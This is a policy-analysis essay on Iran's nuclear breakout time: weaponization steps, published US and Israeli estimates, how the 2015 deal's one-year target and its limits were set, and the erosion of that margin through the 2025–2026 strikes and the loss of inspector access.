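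In February 2020 Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 3.1 months if most of Iran's stock was at 4.5 percent and 4.6 months if it was all at 3.5 percent. The difference was so large because Iran then had 1,113 kg of usable gas, which was more than the 900 kg needed for a bomb at 4.5 percent but less than the 1,250 kg needed at 3.5 percent. At 3.5 percent, Iran would have had to make up the shortfall from natural uranium. The longer figure also includes about three weeks to set up, and the shorter one doesn't. With set-up time in both, the range is 3.5 to 4.6 months. Albright and Burkhard averaged their original figures and reported 3.8 months. That is longer than the worst case they considered credible, and they gave no reason to think it the most likely.

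## Adding the steps from material to weapon

Once a state has enough weapons-grade uranium gas, it still has several steps to complete, which specialists call weaponization:

1. Convert the gas into uranium metal.
2. Cast and machine the metal into a core.
3. Make the non-nuclear components, such as the explosives and the circuits that fire them.
4. Assemble the device.
5. Test it, if the state chooses to.
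6. Make it fit a missile or some other means of delivery.

Iran has already done part of this work. According to Iran Watch, IAEA investigators found that Iran had a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003 and developed several components. In 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it had made 200 grams of uranium metal enriched to 20 percent. But according to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports indicate that Iran still lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system. Anyone estimating Iran's weaponization time therefore has to do so without knowing how much work is left.

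The estimated time to a bomb also depends on what counts as one. US agencies estimate the time needed to build a device suitable for an explosive test, but such a device may be too big for a missile. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably didn't start stockpiling weapons components until the 1980s or early 1990s, according to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026).

### Which steps add time

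To combine the steps, ask whether each one needs the finished uranium. Making the metal, shaping the core and assembling the device all do, so they add their full length to the breakout time. The non-nuclear components don't. A state can make them while its centrifuges run, or years earlier, and they add nothing if they are ready by the time the core is. If they are late, they add only the delay. As a formula:

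**time to a first device = the longer of (enrichment + core) and (other components), + assembly**

Here "core" includes the conversion to metal. States do start later steps before finishing earlier ones. According to Levite and Dalton, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered in 1977 that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium.

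Suppose the core takes two months to make, the other components take ten and assembly takes one. These durations are invented. The table gives the months from a decision to build a bomb until the first device is ready, for three breakout times.

| How the state works | Breakout time of 1 week | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 13¼ | 16 | 25 |
| Enrichment and components start together | 11 | 11 | 15 |
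| Seven months of component work done in advance | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| All components ready in advance | 3¼ | 6 | 15 |
| Components ready, and practice has cut the core to one month | 2¼ | 5 | 14 |

If the breakout time is three months, seven months of advance work cuts the total from 11 months to 6. Finishing the components in advance saves no more time, because they would then have to wait for the core. If the breakout time is 12 months, preparation makes almost no difference. If it is one week, the total can range from 2¼ to 11 months, even when the state overlaps its work, depending on preparations that outsiders may never have seen.

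The total can also be much longer than the warning other governments get. The state that has prepared nothing and has a breakout time of one week needs 11 months, but it doesn't have to touch its declared uranium for almost the first eight. If inspectors notice nothing until then, governments have 3¼ months left. *Steps to Weaponization*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, describes a similar schedule, in which Iran moves its weapons-grade uranium perhaps only two months before finishing its bombs.

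Work on a missile can overlap too. At a Senate hearing in 2010, senators heard an estimate that Iran would need two to five years to build a bomb. General James Cartwright then said that the missile would take another three years, but that this work wouldn't necessarily be "sequential". The total would be three to five years if Iran worked on both at once, and five to eight if it finished the bomb before starting on the missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which recounted the exchange, settled on three to five. One senator was "somewhat astonished" by the estimate for the bomb alone, because every report he had seen gave a year to 18 months.

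### Published estimates for Iran

Before June 2025, estimates of Iran's weaponization time ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch. The next table lists some of the best-known estimates alongside breakout times from the same period. The Congressional Research Service collected most of the American figures. The Israeli figures come from a leaked assessment described by the Arms Control Association and an annual intelligence report covered in JNS's *IDF: Iran can enrich enough uranium for a bomb within four months*. The last two estimates for a bomb come from unnamed sources in a Reuters story, which the Miami Herald ran as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

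| Date | Who made the estimate | Material for one bomb | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal took effect | US government | 2–3 months | about a year |
| June 2020 | Israeli defence officials | 6 months | about 2 years |
| February 2021 | Israeli military intelligence | 4 months | 2 years |
| March–April 2022 | US State Department officials | as little as a week | about a year |
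| Just before June 2025 | US intelligence agencies | probably under a week | 3–6 months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence agencies | no public figure | 9 months to a year |

In 2015 US agencies thought that weaponization would take Iran a year and could be done alongside enrichment. Moniz, then US energy secretary, told the Senate that year that the nuclear deal would raise the breakout time to at least a year. On those assumptions, Iran would have needed about a year to build a bomb with or without the deal. But under the deal it would have had to start enriching almost at once, at plants that inspectors were watching, instead of leaving enrichment until the last few months.

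The Israeli estimate for a bomb stayed at two years while the estimate for the material fell. Major General Tamir Hayman, the head of military intelligence, explained why when he left the post later in 2021. He said Iran had made great progress in enrichment but none in other areas, according to Janes' *Israeli military intelligence chief says Iran still two years from nuclear weapon*.

Two former Israeli officials, Amos Yadlin and Ephraim Asculai, tested the two-year figure in INSS's *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?* (2021), published by a research institute in Tel Aviv. They asked how Iran could still be two years away when it had more than eight times the enriched uranium that the deal allowed. They worked through three cases:

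- In the pessimistic case, Iran has secretly made most of the components. Enrichment takes three months and the remaining weapons work another three, with some overlap, for a total of four to six months.
- In the probable case, enrichment takes five months and the weapons work six. Three months of that work overlap with enrichment, so the total is eight months, or up to a year with delays.
- In the optimistic case, enrichment takes six months, and only then does Iran begin 18 months of weapons work. The total is two years.

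The probable and optimistic cases are 16 months apart. Twelve of those months come from the length of the weapons work, three from the overlap and one from enrichment. Yadlin and Asculai preferred the probable case and called the two-year estimate extreme. That estimate relied on the view that Iran had done no weapons work since 2003, a view they considered relatively strong but risky.

The American estimate fell from about a year in 2022 to between three and six months in 2025. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. In mid-2024 the intelligence agencies stopped saying that Iran wasn't undertaking the key work needed for a testable device. They may have concluded that Iran had learned more, or they may have had a simpler bomb in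 mind. Enrichment explains little of the change, since it would have taken only about a week in either year.

Reuters's sources said that the strikes of June 2025 had lengthened the total to between nine months and a year, and that two months of war in early 2026 hadn't changed it. Nobody has said publicly how that time divides between recovering and enriching uranium and weaponization. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that a bomb would work as intended. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*, by Stephen N R, reports that inspectors were still shut out of the damaged sites in November 2026 and finds no verified evidence that Iran had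 used their absence to move toward a bomb.

### Why most figures stop at the material

Henderson's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2021) notes that opinions differ on what counts as a nuclear weapons capability, but that most people accept having enough material for one device as the threshold. Levite and Dalton attribute this choice to material being a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and measure comparatively well. Weaponization has no unit equivalent to the separative work unit (SWU), which measures enrichment effort.

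Work on the weapon itself is also much easier to hide. Iran Watch says a state could make the non-nuclear components on a laboratory scale. Outsiders who notice the work may not be able to tell what it is for. Ariel Levite, a former deputy head of Israel's atomic energy commission, wrote in 2014 for the Carnegie Endowment that many of the activities a weapons programme needs have other explanations, such as conventional arms or peaceful research. The IAEA's non-proliferation mandate covers nuclear material and related activities, and no other international body has a formal mandate to assess the rest of a weapons programme.

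Estimates of weaponization time also depend on how well people work together. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticizes technical studies for ignoring whether a state's bureaucracy can carry out its plan. Even insiders get the timing wrong. Levite and Dalton cite Iraqi scientists who apparently promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible. Foreign experts, who mostly come from countries with nuclear weapons, may overestimate the time a newcomer needs because they assume it would be as careful as their own laboratories.

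In the past, the time needed to produce the material was also a reasonable guide to the time needed to build a weapon. Yadlin and Asculai write that in most, if not all, of the countries that built nuclear weapons, producing the material took longer than developing the explosive mechanism. By 2025 this was no longer true for Iran, where nearly all of the estimated three to six months needed to build a weapon was for steps not counted in breakout time.

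### Which endpoint to use

The Arms Control Association argues that leaving out the later steps makes the danger look more immediate than it is. People who think a state must be stopped before it has enough material for one bomb may see a short breakout time as a reason for a military strike, even though governments would still have some time to intervene after that point. Critics of the 2015 deal made a similar complaint. That February, FPRI, a foreign-policy institute in Philadelphia, wrote that the Obama administration was benefiting from a common misconception that Iran was eight weeks from a weapon, which made almost any deal look better by comparison.

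FPRI also doubted that one bomb's worth of material was a meaningful threshold, since testing the design would use up the only bomb and alert the world. It defined "nominal" breakout time as the time to produce one bomb's worth, and "effective" breakout time as the time to produce enough material to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon. Effective breakout would require at least two bombs' worth, and more if the first test failed. Other writers have used "effective" for the time to a deliverable weapon, including the missile, so the term is useful only when it is defined.

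Some estimates have seemed further apart than they were because people confused their endpoints. In February 2021 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said that Iran could be weeks from having enough material for a bomb. Days later Israeli military intelligence said that a bomb would take two years, which Al-Monitor (2021) described as "a completely different forecast". The Israeli estimate for the material alone was four months, so the two governments disagreed by months rather than years.

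Reports of the same estimate can also give different endpoints. The Arms Control Association describes the six months in the leaked 2020 assessment as the time to produce the material. The Times of Israel's *Iran edging closer to nuclear bomb, Israeli defense officials assess* describes it as the time to produce "all the components of an atomic bomb". The Association's description is more plausible, since other analysts then estimated three to six months for the material alone. Israeli army intelligence also used a two-year figure that January, but for developing a missile that could carry a warhead once Iran had the material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran will have enough material for a nuclear bomb within the year*.

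The case against counting the later steps is that other governments may not be able to use the time those steps take. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that Iran could finish the remaining weaponization tasks in several months, doing much of the work in secret and possibly underground. Iran could also prepare to make the core before it had the weapons-grade uranium. Once the uranium had left the sites known to inspectors, governments might know they had a few months but not where to act.

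This is a strong objection to adding a year or two of weaponization to the response window. If a government plans around the two-year estimate and Iran turns out to match the pessimistic case, the bomb will be ready at least 18 months before the government expects it. When judging whether others could respond in time, it is safer to count only the time until the material is ready, or until the state could move it out of sight, if that comes sooner. But breakout time is still a poor estimate of how soon a state could have a bomb. An analyst estimating that should give a range for the whole job, and say whether it ends with a test device or a missile warhead and how much work they assume the state has already done.

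## Setting a policy target: the one-year goal of the 2015 Iran deal

When six world powers began negotiating a lasting nuclear deal with Iran in early 2014, US officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. By the end of the talks, they insisted on at least a year. Their technical staff could calculate which limits on Iran's programme would produce a one-year breakout time, but the choice of a year, rather than nine months or 18, was a matter of judgement and politics.

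### How a year became the goal

The interim deal of November 2013 had set a different standard for a final agreement. It called for an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", but the two sides understood this so differently that it was little help in choosing a limit. Gary Samore, formerly the White House's top adviser on weapons of mass destruction, said Iran wanted to fuel its power reactor at Bushehr, which would take 50,000 to 60,000 of its centrifuges. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department adviser on non-proliferation until June 2013, pointed out in Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014) that Russia already supplied Bushehr's fuel. A modern research reactor would need about 700 centrifuges if Iran fed them with low-enriched uranium, or 3,500 if it started from natural uranium.

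Samore proposed a one-year breakout time in a February 2014 Bloomberg interview, *Obama Weapons Expert*: "What we'd settle for, I think, is a year." He expected the White House to agree if Iran did. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, traced the history of the benchmark and found no earlier prominent mention. Samore had long considered a year a comfortable margin. While he still worked for Obama, US officials persuaded Israel that Iran was at least a year from a weapon, which made an Israeli strike less likely. He called a year "a very long period of time", according to the Associated Press story *Iran Needs Year to Develop Nuclear Weapon*.

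Others considered shorter breakout times. Einhorn recommended a minimum of 6 to 12 months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). On 8 April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iran's breakout time was then about two months. According to Iran Watch's transcript, he said six to twelve months would be "significantly more", but that he wasn't promising to settle for that.

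By October Kerry was publicly committed to "a minimum of a year". Early in 2015 Antony Blinken, then his deputy, told the Senate that this was the administration's "entire focus", and Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called it the "key red line". In April Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, called a one-year breakout an "absolute, unshakeable requirement" in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest and Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz* (2015). The one-year figure had been a former official's guess at an acceptable compromise fourteen months earlier.

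### What the year was for

Einhorn described how governments would use the time. If the evidence of a dash was ambiguous, inspectors and intelligence agencies would first have to clarify it. Diplomats would privately press Iran to stop. The IAEA's board would meet and perhaps refer the case to the UN Security Council, which would debate sanctions or force. Meanwhile, the United States and others would impose their own sanctions. These steps "could take many months", and he thought a military strike would have more support if governments had tried them first.

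But Einhorn gave no total. He wrote that there was "no definite answer" to how long the breakout time should be, because it depended on how soon others would detect a dash and how severe a response Iran expected. A shorter time would be enough with better monitoring or a more credible threat. The choice would ultimately be "a political judgment".

Other officials were thinking of different responses, which need different amounts of time. Samore wanted a year because it was "more than enough time to destroy the facility". An air campaign needs far less. International Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that the United States could launch strikes within days, so 6, 12 and 24 months differed little in practice. Six months would have been plenty for the response Kerry described. He told the senators that sanctions wouldn't make the difference once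 Iran was openly breaking out, and that the United States would probably respond immediately.

Sanctions take longer to work. Robert Menendez, the committee's chairman, reminded Kerry that every round had needed at least six months before it could be enforced, and then more time to enforce. Chin and Lincy found the rationale for the one-year benchmark unclear and quoted the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who called it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to change Iran's mind within a year.

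A year is thus more time than a strike requires and probably less than sanctions require. It makes most sense as time to confirm the evidence, consult allies and try diplomacy before using force, though the same reasoning would support nine or 15 months. Samore, quoted by FPRI, also gave a political explanation, saying the administration needed a one-year figure to "sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

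A stricter way to set a target is to estimate how long detection and response would take and add the two together. This follows from Kahl's definition, in *Inflection Point*, of a breakout capability as the point at which Iran could produce the material too quickly or secretly for others to detect it and respond in time. Olli Heinonen came close to this method in the Washington Institute fact sheet. He allowed about three months to confirm a concealed violation and warned that only three or four months would then remain to act. That remainder fits the breakout time of seven to eight months that he had calculated for 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. If the breakout time really were a year, governments would have eight or nine months to act.

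Working out which limits would produce a one-year breakout time was more rigorous. In a background briefing published by Iran Watch as *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks* (2015), a US official listed seven national laboratories and two weapons plants that had contributed. Each of the six powers ran its own model without showing it to the others, and the official described the results as "remarkably similar". Outside experts with security clearances also reviewed some of the American proposals. The six models' agreement is good evidence that the limits would produce about a year, but it has no bearing on whether a year was enough.

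### The limits behind the year

Moniz said that a one-year breakout time depended on "three numbers together": the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stockpile and its enrichment level. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, of which about 5,000 would enrich uranium. It would also cut its stockpile from 10,000 kg to 300 kg and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. Other limits helped keep these numbers in place or blocked other routes to a bomb. The table draws on Moniz's briefing and on *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide to the deal.

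| Limit | Purpose | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 working centrifuges, all first-generation IR-1s | Keeps enrichment slow | 10 years |
| No full-scale testing of advanced centrifuges | Delays faster machines | 10 years, with some easing after 8 |
| 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | Denies Iran a head start | 15 years |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most | Leaves more of the work undone | 15 years |
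| No uranium at the underground Fordow plant | Keeps enrichment at Natanz | 15 years |
| No separation of plutonium from spent fuel | Blocks the plutonium route | 15 years |
| Monitoring of uranium mines | Makes a secret supply harder to hide | 25 years |
| Arak's spent fuel leaves the country | Removes the plutonium it contains | Life of the reactor |
| Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Helps to find secret sites | No end date |

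The 3.67 percent enrichment cap does much to lengthen breakout time. At that level, a 300 kg stock of gas holds little more than a quarter of the uranium needed for one bomb. At 20 percent, the same stock would be more than enough, and 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich the required amount to weapons grade in about six weeks.

The research limits had almost no effect on breakout time at the start of the deal, but were meant to keep it from shrinking later. Heinonen thought Iran would need at least three years to run its most advanced designs on a semi-industrial scale, and that those designs might be 10 to 20 times as productive as the IR-1. Iran had to take apart its large test cascades of IR-2m and IR-4 machines. It could keep testing the newer IR-6 and IR-8 throughout, but had to wait eight and a half years before expanding those tests to groups of 30 machines. The deal did not allow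 Iran to accumulate enriched uranium from any of these tests.

The one-year target also depended on the redesign of the Arak reactor, even though the uranium calculation leaves it out, because a state can take whichever route to a bomb is faster. According to Einhorn, the reactor as first designed could have produced almost 8 kg of plutonium a year, about one bomb's worth. It was unfinished in early 2014, so this route would then have taken two to three years. But once the reactor had run for some time and its used fuel had cooled, Iran could have seized the fuel and extracted the plutonium at a secret plant in well under a year. The redesigned reactor would produce less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, according to the Arms Control Association. In *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, Richard Nephew (2015), a former US negotiator, estimated from the time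 Iran had already spent building Arak that it couldn't have another reactor like the original until at least 2035.

### Trading uranium for centrifuges

Many combinations of limits give the same breakout time. The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculations for the 2015 limits, with 0.9 SWU a year from each IR-1. The last column gives the number of IR-1s that would keep the breakout time at 11.6 months.

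| Stock of 3.67% gas (kg) | Work for one bomb (SWU) | Months with 5,060 IR-1s | IR-1s for 11.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,360 | 14.1 | 6,140 |
| 300 | 4,420 | 11.6 | 5,060 |
| 500 | 3,790 | 10.0 | 4,340 |
| 700 | 3,160 | 8.3 | 3,620 |
| 1,100 | 1,920 | 5.1 | 2,200 |

If Iran held 1,100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas instead of 300 kg, its breakout time would fall from a year to about five months, because it would have enough for one bomb and could skip the slow first stage of enriching natural uranium. Iran would then have to give up more than half of its centrifuges to bring the breakout time back to a year. A stock above 1,100 kg would speed up later bombs but hardly affect the time to the first. Einhorn made the same point and put the threshold at 1,000 to 1,200 kg.

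He also reported estimates from the Institute for Science and International Security, whose simulations of real cascades give longer breakout times but a similar trade-off between the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. With 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran would need 12 months if it had 500 kg of gas enriched to 3.5 percent and about six months if it had 1,500 kg. With 1,500 kg and only 2,000 centrifuges, it would need 12 to 14 months.

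The negotiators traded the number of centrifuges against the amount of uranium Iran could keep. According to FPRI, the United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran insisted that it would never destroy centrifuges, and by early 2015 the press was reporting a likely limit of 4,000 to 6,500. The Americans could accept more machines because Iran would keep far less uranium. Moniz said they could "shift around a little bit" on both numbers while holding to the year. The official at the March briefing explained that any concession in one place had to be offset in another.

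FPRI objected that a cap on uranium was weaker than a cap on centrifuges, even if both gave a one-year breakout time on paper. Running centrifuges keep producing enriched uranium, so Iran would have to keep removing it to stay under the cap. It could pretend that a conversion plant had broken down or that a shipment was late. At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s produce about 120 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent each month. A three-month "delay" would therefore let Iran complete three months of a breakout without enriching above the permitted level. Under a low centrifuge cap, Iran would have to install more machines to gain the same advantage, which is harder to pass off as an accident. The objection is a good one because, although inspectors would soon notice the extra gas, governments might spend months deciding whether a late shipment was the start of a breakout.

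### After years 10 and 15

Moniz promised a breakout time of at least a year for "at least the next ten years", as JTA's *Moniz* (2015) reported. That time would fall from year 11. Iran's long-term plan wasn't public, but the Belfer Center guide cites reports that Iran planned to replace all its working IR-1s with a few thousand of the faster IR-2ms or IR-4s by the end of year 13. After that, Iran planned to install IR-6s and IR-8s, and could have had more than 1,000 of each available.

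If Iran had 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, each producing 3.6 SWU a year, it would need about five months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb while the 300 kg stockpile limit was in force. That limit and the cap on enrichment would lapse after year 15 of the deal. With 1,100 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, the same centrifuges would need about two months. With enough uranium enriched to 20 percent, they would need about 17 days. Iran could also add more centrifuges, since their number would no longer be limited.

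Obama told NPR in April 2015, according to its transcript, that a more relevant fear was that by years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department said that he had misspoken. When NPR asked again in August, he said that breakout time would return to roughly its current level, "a matter of months", according to NPR's *Obama: Iran Will Face Longer Breakout Time* (2015).

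The August answer fits years 13 to 15 better, because the limits on stockpile and enrichment would still apply. The April answer could become accurate soon afterwards. Contributors to the Belfer Center guide also disagreed about year 15. Some expected a breakout time of two to three months and others a few weeks, depending on how well the advanced centrifuges worked. Obama was less accurate when he said in April that the deal would keep breakout time at a year or more for 13 to 15 years. The centrifuge limit behind the one-year figure lasted only ten years. Nobody could test any of these forecasts, because the United States left the deal in 2018.

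### Supporters and critics

Supporters presented the one-year breakout time as proof that the deal would roll back Iran's programme. Their best argument was a comparison with having no deal. Iran was already two to three months from having enough uranium for a bomb, and the Belfer Center guide judged that without limits it might eventually cut this to weeks or days. Obama argued that the deal was worth having even if Iran's government never changed, since a later president would have the same options and know more about the programme. In August he asked why it was a bad deal to gain 15 years and then be back in the same position.

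Critics said a year was too little. Menendez told Kerry that Congress hadn't imposed years of sanctions to gain only 6 to 12 months of warning. According to the opening statement at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* hearing (2014), even a year was unlikely to be enough if Iran kept most of its infrastructure and the sanctions were gone, and the only response left would probably be military.

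In an article reprinted by Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*, the former CIA director Michael Hayden, Heinonen and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh pointed out that several intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and its laboratories would all want to examine the evidence. It could be months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to present a case to the president. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on slow measures such as sanctions. But the same delays would use up all of a two-month breakout time, so they are also a reason to prefer a year to the shorter breakout time in 2015.

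The critics' stronger argument concerned what would happen when the limits expired. In a March 2015 address to Congress (The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu Speech*, 2015), the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called a year "very short" and said that Israel's own estimate was even shorter. He then warned of an "even greater danger" that Iran could get the bomb "by keeping the deal". Once the restrictions expired, he argued, Iran could legally install the 190,000 centrifuges its supreme leader wanted and be weeks away from an entire arsenal.

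The arithmetic supports Netanyahu. Even if all 190,000 centrifuges were old IR-1s, they could turn low-enriched uranium into a bomb's worth of material about every four days. Iran could build up that capacity without violating the deal, so inspectors would have no violation to report until Iran began enriching uranium for a bomb, which would be too late for most responses. Supporters could reply that 15 years was a long time and that Iran might change. Netanyahu didn't expect it to, and he wanted the restrictions to last until its behaviour changed. He believed that continued pressure would produce such a deal, and Obama thought it wouldn't. Breakout calculations couldn't settle that disagreement, which was behind much of the dispute.

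Opponents in Congress failed to block the deal in September 2015, and its nuclear limits took effect in January 2016.

### Choosing a target and stating it

A target measured in months gives negotiators a common unit for limits that are otherwise hard to compare. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, an earlier commentary by Nephew, called breakout times "usefully quantitative" for this reason. In the table above, an extra 200 kg of gas shortens breakout time about as much as 700 extra centrifuges. Iran could give up uranium to keep centrifuges it regarded as a matter of national pride, and the Americans could check that the breakout time was still a year.

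Negotiators bargaining over breakout time can easily undervalue anything that doesn't change the figure. Detecting a breakout attempt a month sooner through inspections gives governments as much extra time as adding a month to breakout time, but the figure stays the same. Location doesn't change it either. FPRI argued that Iran would be foolish to attempt a breakout at Natanz, which was vulnerable to air strikes. A breakout at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, would take longer but could be more dangerous, because bombs might not stop it.

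The negotiators addressed inspections and Fordow in separate rules, but public debate was narrower. War on the Rocks observed during the talks that people rarely proposed a baseline for success other than breakout time. Anyone setting a similar target could avoid part of this problem by first listing the planned responses and how long each would take, then choosing a breakout time long enough for them. The published target should also include its duration and main assumptions. "At least 12 months, for ten years, if Iran leaves its stored centrifuges alone" would have been harder to promote than "a year", but it would have helped Congress judge the deal.

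## Checking whether the figure served its purpose

The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year from one bomb's worth of material for a little over three years. By 2022 the estimate had fallen to about a week, where it stayed for another three years until the bombing of June 2025 made it impossible to calculate. Nobody has found evidence that Iran ever tried to break out, so we can't tell from these years whether a year of warning would have been enough. But people also expected breakout time to serve other purposes, such as predicting Iran's behaviour, and we can compare those expectations with what happened.

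### From a year to less than a week

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, still put its breakout time at about 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in steps, telling the IAEA in advance.

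| Date | Event | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | The deal's nuclear limits take effect | about 12 months |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | about 12 months |
| May 2019 | Iran begins to exceed the limits | starts to fall |
| June 2020 | Iran holds more than a tonne of low-enriched uranium | 3–6 months |
| January–April 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 20%, then to 60% | weeks (US), 4 months (Israel) |
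| Spring 2022 | Iran's 60% stock nears one bomb's worth | as little as a week |
| July 2024 | Blinken, the US secretary of state, updates the US estimate | one or two weeks |
| May 2025 | The US Defense Intelligence Agency reports | probably under a week |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb the enrichment plants | no official figure |
| February 2026 | A second war begins | no official figure |
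| November 2026 | Iran still bars inspectors from the bombed sites | no official figure |

In February 2021 Iran also shut inspectors out of the workshops where it makes and assembles centrifuges. This barely affected breakout estimates at the time, because inspectors could still count the machines installed in the enrichment plants, but it mattered much more once those plants were destroyed.

### The bombing and the end of inspections

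Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes destroyed nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The Institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the known plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. They agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

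The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A truce followed in April, then in June a memorandum to end the war, but that autumn Vice President JD Vance was still proposing talks on ending it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 12 November Trump said the United States didn't need a deal with Iran. On 1 December he said it was no longer seeking one, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

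Inspectors are still shut out of Iran's bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says monitoring can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

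The much-quoted figure of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 the agency's inspectors had not seen it for 17 months. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and it mentioned the traffic again in its 13 November report.

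Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has visited. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels.

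Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October that he had no evidence of repairs at the damaged plants. Iran may therefore have no working enrichment plant, or it may have one that outsiders have never seen.

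### Capacity and intent

Breakout time measures how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb, but critics have long complained that people treat it as a sign that the state will build one. International Crisis Group pointed out in 2015 that Iran had spent four years less than six months from a bomb's worth of material without building a weapon. From 2022 to 2025, Iran was only a week or two away and still did not build one.

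One possible reason is that a short breakout time removes only one of the obstacles to a dash for a bomb. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, testified in 2012 that Iran took "a cost-benefit approach" to nuclear decisions, and the risks included war. In 2015 FPRI suggested that the prospect of a prompt attack might deter Iran more than that of lengthy diplomacy. Iran's restraint after 2022 fits that suggestion, but it fits equally well with Iran never having decided that it wanted a bomb.

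The best defence of measuring capacity is that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but they can't verify a government's intentions. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how American and Israeli intelligence agreed before the 2025 strikes that Iran could break out quickly, but disagreed about what it would build next. The Americans expected a deliverable weapon to take at least three months, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could make a crude device in 15 days.

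Intentions can also change. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons a necessity, according to Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026). If she is right, Iran's restraint before the wars is a poor guide to what it will do now. A physical limit on its uranium would have been useful whether or not Iran's leaders decided they needed nuclear weapons.

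### Secret sites

Crisis Group shared Acton's view that the focus on breakout distracted governments from the greater risk of a sneak-out. Iran built Natanz and Fordow in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them. The new plant at Isfahan is a milder case because Iran declared it. But under a reporting rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, it should have given the IAEA design information as soon as it decided to build.

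Defenders of the measure reply that a long breakout time at declared sites pushes a violator toward secret work, which is slower and riskier. How much slower depends on how much enriched uranium the state already has. Suppose Iran had a hidden plant with 170 IR-6 centrifuges, each producing 6.6 SWU a year. If the plant used all the enriched uranium that the 2015 deal allowed and made up the rest from natural uranium, it would need almost four years to produce enough for one bomb. With 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, it would need about six weeks.

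The limits on Iran's stockpile also slowed the secret route, which critics overlook when they treat breakout and sneak-out as separate problems. But a larger hidden plant, with 3,000 IR-6 centrifuges, could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in less than three months, even starting from the small stock the deal allowed. Governments would still have needed inspectors to look for a plant of that size.

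### One untested bomb

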